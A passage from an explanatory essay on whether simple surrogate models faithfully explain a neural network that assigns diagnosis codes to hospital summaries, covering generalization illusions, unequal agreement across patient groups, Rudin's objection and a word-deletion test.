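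A method that also aligned the students' internal layers with the teacher's did better, with accuracies of 86%, 67% and 58% when every image had a digit. It requires access to the teacher's internals and a student with layers, so it can't be applied to a linear regression.

The correlation in this experiment was artificial and perfect, but hospital records contain weaker correlations of the same kind. If one ward treats most of the heart-failure patients and its template always includes the same sentence, words from that sentence will predict the network's output for heart failure. A student may select those words even if the network doesn't use them. Test summaries from the same hospital use the same template, so the problem won't show up in the agreement score.

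Simplifying a network directly can also hide differences that appear only on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then kept only a few dimensions of the vectors that determine attention, a common step in studying how such networks work. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified version often gave different answers.

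Another simplification, which made the network attend to only one position at a time, handled deeper nesting slightly better than the original network. Someone studying the simplified version would instead have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the next character in Java programs and simplified one attention component at a time. When the task was to repeat a word from earlier in the program, simplifying one component left 75% of the predictions unchanged on Java but as few as 61% on other programming languages. Programs with deeper nesting than the training data showed no such drop. So a copy may match the network equally well after one kind of change in the inputs but less well after another, and the only way to find out is to test the kind that matters. These experiments simplified parts of a network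 rather than training a separate student, so they support the general warning but don't show how large the effect would be for linear copies.

### Patients for whom the copy is worse

An average score can also hide poor agreement for some groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this on four datasets. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on half of each dataset, fitted the explanations on another 30%, and measured agreement on data used in neither step. Their global students were additive curves and small decision trees. For students of the neural networks, the table shows the gap in percentage points between overall agreement and agreement for the worst-served group.

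| Network predicts | Groups compared | Curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps between groups depend on the measure. For a tree that copied the logistic regression on the intensive-care data, agreement on yes-or-no decisions differed between men and women by 1.2 points, but AUC differed by 8.1 points. When most predictions are negative, as they are for rare diagnosis codes, two models can agree on nearly all decisions and still rank patients differently.

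The worst-served group wasn't always the smallest. Giving every group equal weight in the tree's training data didn't reduce the gaps between groups on most datasets, and it made one gap much larger. With local explanations, the gaps grew when Balagopalan and colleagues allowed fewer features, so a short word list may serve some patients worse than others.

Unequal errors can make a fair network look unfair, or the reverse. If f is the network's output and g is the student's, then

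(student's gap between groups) − (network's gap) = mean(g − f) in group 1 − mean(g − f) in group 2

Suppose the network gives a code an average probability of 0.10 for both women and men, while the student's averages are 0.07 for women and 0.12 for men. An auditor who looked only at the student would find a gap of five percentage points that doesn't exist in the network.

The lasso partly limits this kind of error because, as explained earlier, no word's covariance with the residual can exceed α. If "female" occurs once in half of the training summaries and never in the rest, the average errors in the two halves can differ by at most 4α, which is 0.04 on the log scale when α is 0.01. But this restricts only the averages. The student could be off by 0.1 for every man and by 2 for every woman, and both averages would still be zero if overestimates and underestimates were equally common within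 each group.

More recent tests on text also found unequal explanations. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) applied six local explanation methods, including LIME, to five language models. Two of their three datasets consisted of sentence pairs that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". All six methods showed significant gender differences in faithfulness and other measures of quality, even when the models' training data was balanced. Wood-Doughty and colleagues warn that medical models can perpetuate disparities in their training data, but they don't report agreement by sex, age or ethnicity.

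### Rudin's objection and three replies

Rudin argues that explaining a black box after training can't justify trusting it. An explanation that reproduced the model completely would make the model unnecessary, so any explanation of a model that is still needed must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%. If people can't tell whether an explanation is correct, they can't know whether to trust the explanation or the model. Even if the two models made identical predictions, they might use completely different features, so Rudin suggests calling such copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

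The argument is strongest against copies presented as reproducing the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true without replacing the network. For example, anyone who can run the network can check the statement "Deleting 'pneumonia' from this summary lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30."

Wood-Doughty and colleagues first reply that they measure faithfulness, so users can decide whether a student is faithful enough for their purpose. This answers the complaint that nobody knows how often the student is wrong. But they measure faithfulness as agreement on outputs, and the "ventilator" student would easily score well on that measure.

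They also suggest checking that student and network agree on a high-stakes prediction before using the student to explain it. This is a sensible minimum, since a student that rejects a code can hardly explain why the network assigned it. Chlenski and colleagues' results suggest that agreement helps a little. On questions that both models answered correctly, r² for the effects of deletions was 0.559 when the answer was yes and 0.508 when it was no, which still left around half of the variation unexplained. It was about 0.43 when they included the questions that one or both models got wrong. In the invented example, the student's explanation is wrong for every summary that contains both words, even though the student and the network agree perfectly on those summaries.

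Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to find the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer. Qwen found it 82% of the time when one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, against 47% for the other questions and 29% by chance. Choosing the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not improve its accuracy. A student's explanation may likewise be more trustworthy when one or two words account for most of its prediction, as White's results also suggested.

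Their last reply is that a sceptic could use the student in place of the network. The coefficients would then describe exactly how the hospital's system works, so faithfulness would no longer be in question. But the DR-CAML student's micro F1 against the true codes is about two fifths lower than the network's. Rudin's claim that simple models usually match complex ones mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests, rather than raw text.

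*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The student's low score doesn't prove this, because a better interpretable model may exist, but it does show that replacing the network with this student would lead to many more coding mistakes. Replacing the network would also leave its past decisions unexplained.

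### Deleting the words and running the network again

A stronger check tests whether the network responds to changes as the student predicts.

1. Choose summaries that neither model saw in training and to which the network assigns the code. Record the network's log-probability for each.
2. For each summary, find the five words that contribute most to the student's prediction. If a word occurs c times and has a coefficient of w, the student predicts that deleting every occurrence will change the log-probability by −cw.
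3. Delete one of these words throughout the summary, run the network again and record the actual change.
4. Do the same with randomly chosen words that occur equally often and have coefficients of zero.
5. Across many summaries, compare the actual changes with the student's predictions and with the changes from deleting random words.

The invented pneumonia student from earlier can illustrate the possible results. The network's original probability is 0.90, and its responses here are also invented.

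| Word deleted | Change the student predicts | Network's new probability | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia (3 times) | −2.7 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| infiltrate (once) | −0.6 | 0.50 | −0.59 |
| antibiotics (twice) | −0.6 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| Random words | 0 | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.02 to 0.01 |

The network uses "infiltrate", as the student predicts. It also uses "pneumonia", but much less than the student predicts, perhaps because repeated mentions add little. Deleting "antibiotics" has no more effect than deleting a random word, so the word is probably a proxy for something else.

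A small change in the output after deleting a word doesn't prove that the network ignores that word. If the summary contains both "pneumonia" and "consolidation" and the network needs only one of them, deleting either alone won't change the output. The test should therefore also delete groups of related words. Very high probabilities are another problem, because a fall from 0.999 to 0.95 changes the log-probability by only 0.05. The same fall changes the log-odds by about 4, which is another reason to fit the students to log-odds.

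Deletion can also produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the gap. Dhaini and colleagues therefore also used a gentler test that partly masks each word's vector, which requires access to the network's internals. Replacing the word is simpler. Chormai and colleagues replaced each digit with a different digit instead of blanking the corner, and one could similarly replace "ventilator" with "monitor". The student's predicted change is then the difference between the two words' coefficients, multiplied by the number of occurrences.

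Scores from deletion tests are hard to compare between networks. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models that each take four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Deleting the inputs in order of importance lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores higher because its model relies on fewer inputs.

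Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any order of deletion could produce, then measuring where the explanation's score falls between them. For a summary of 1,485 words, even their faster search would need about 11 million runs of the network if it kept five candidate orders at each step. Comparing the student's words with random words in the same network takes far less computation and avoids most of the problem.

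Deleting 20 of the students' words and 20 random words, one at a time, from each of 500 summaries would take 20,000 runs of the network, about six times as many as one pass over the test set. Each run returns probabilities for all 8,922 codes, so deleting one word tests every student that uses it. Separating the results by patient group would also show whether the explanations are less accurate for some patients.

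The test requires running the network on altered text. Stored predictions are enough to fit the students, but they can't show how the network would have responded to a different summary. A hospital that buys its coding software would therefore need the vendor's permission to submit edited summaries. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) make a similar point in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, where they argue that observed data can't establish whether explanations are equally good for different groups without assumptions about cause and effect.
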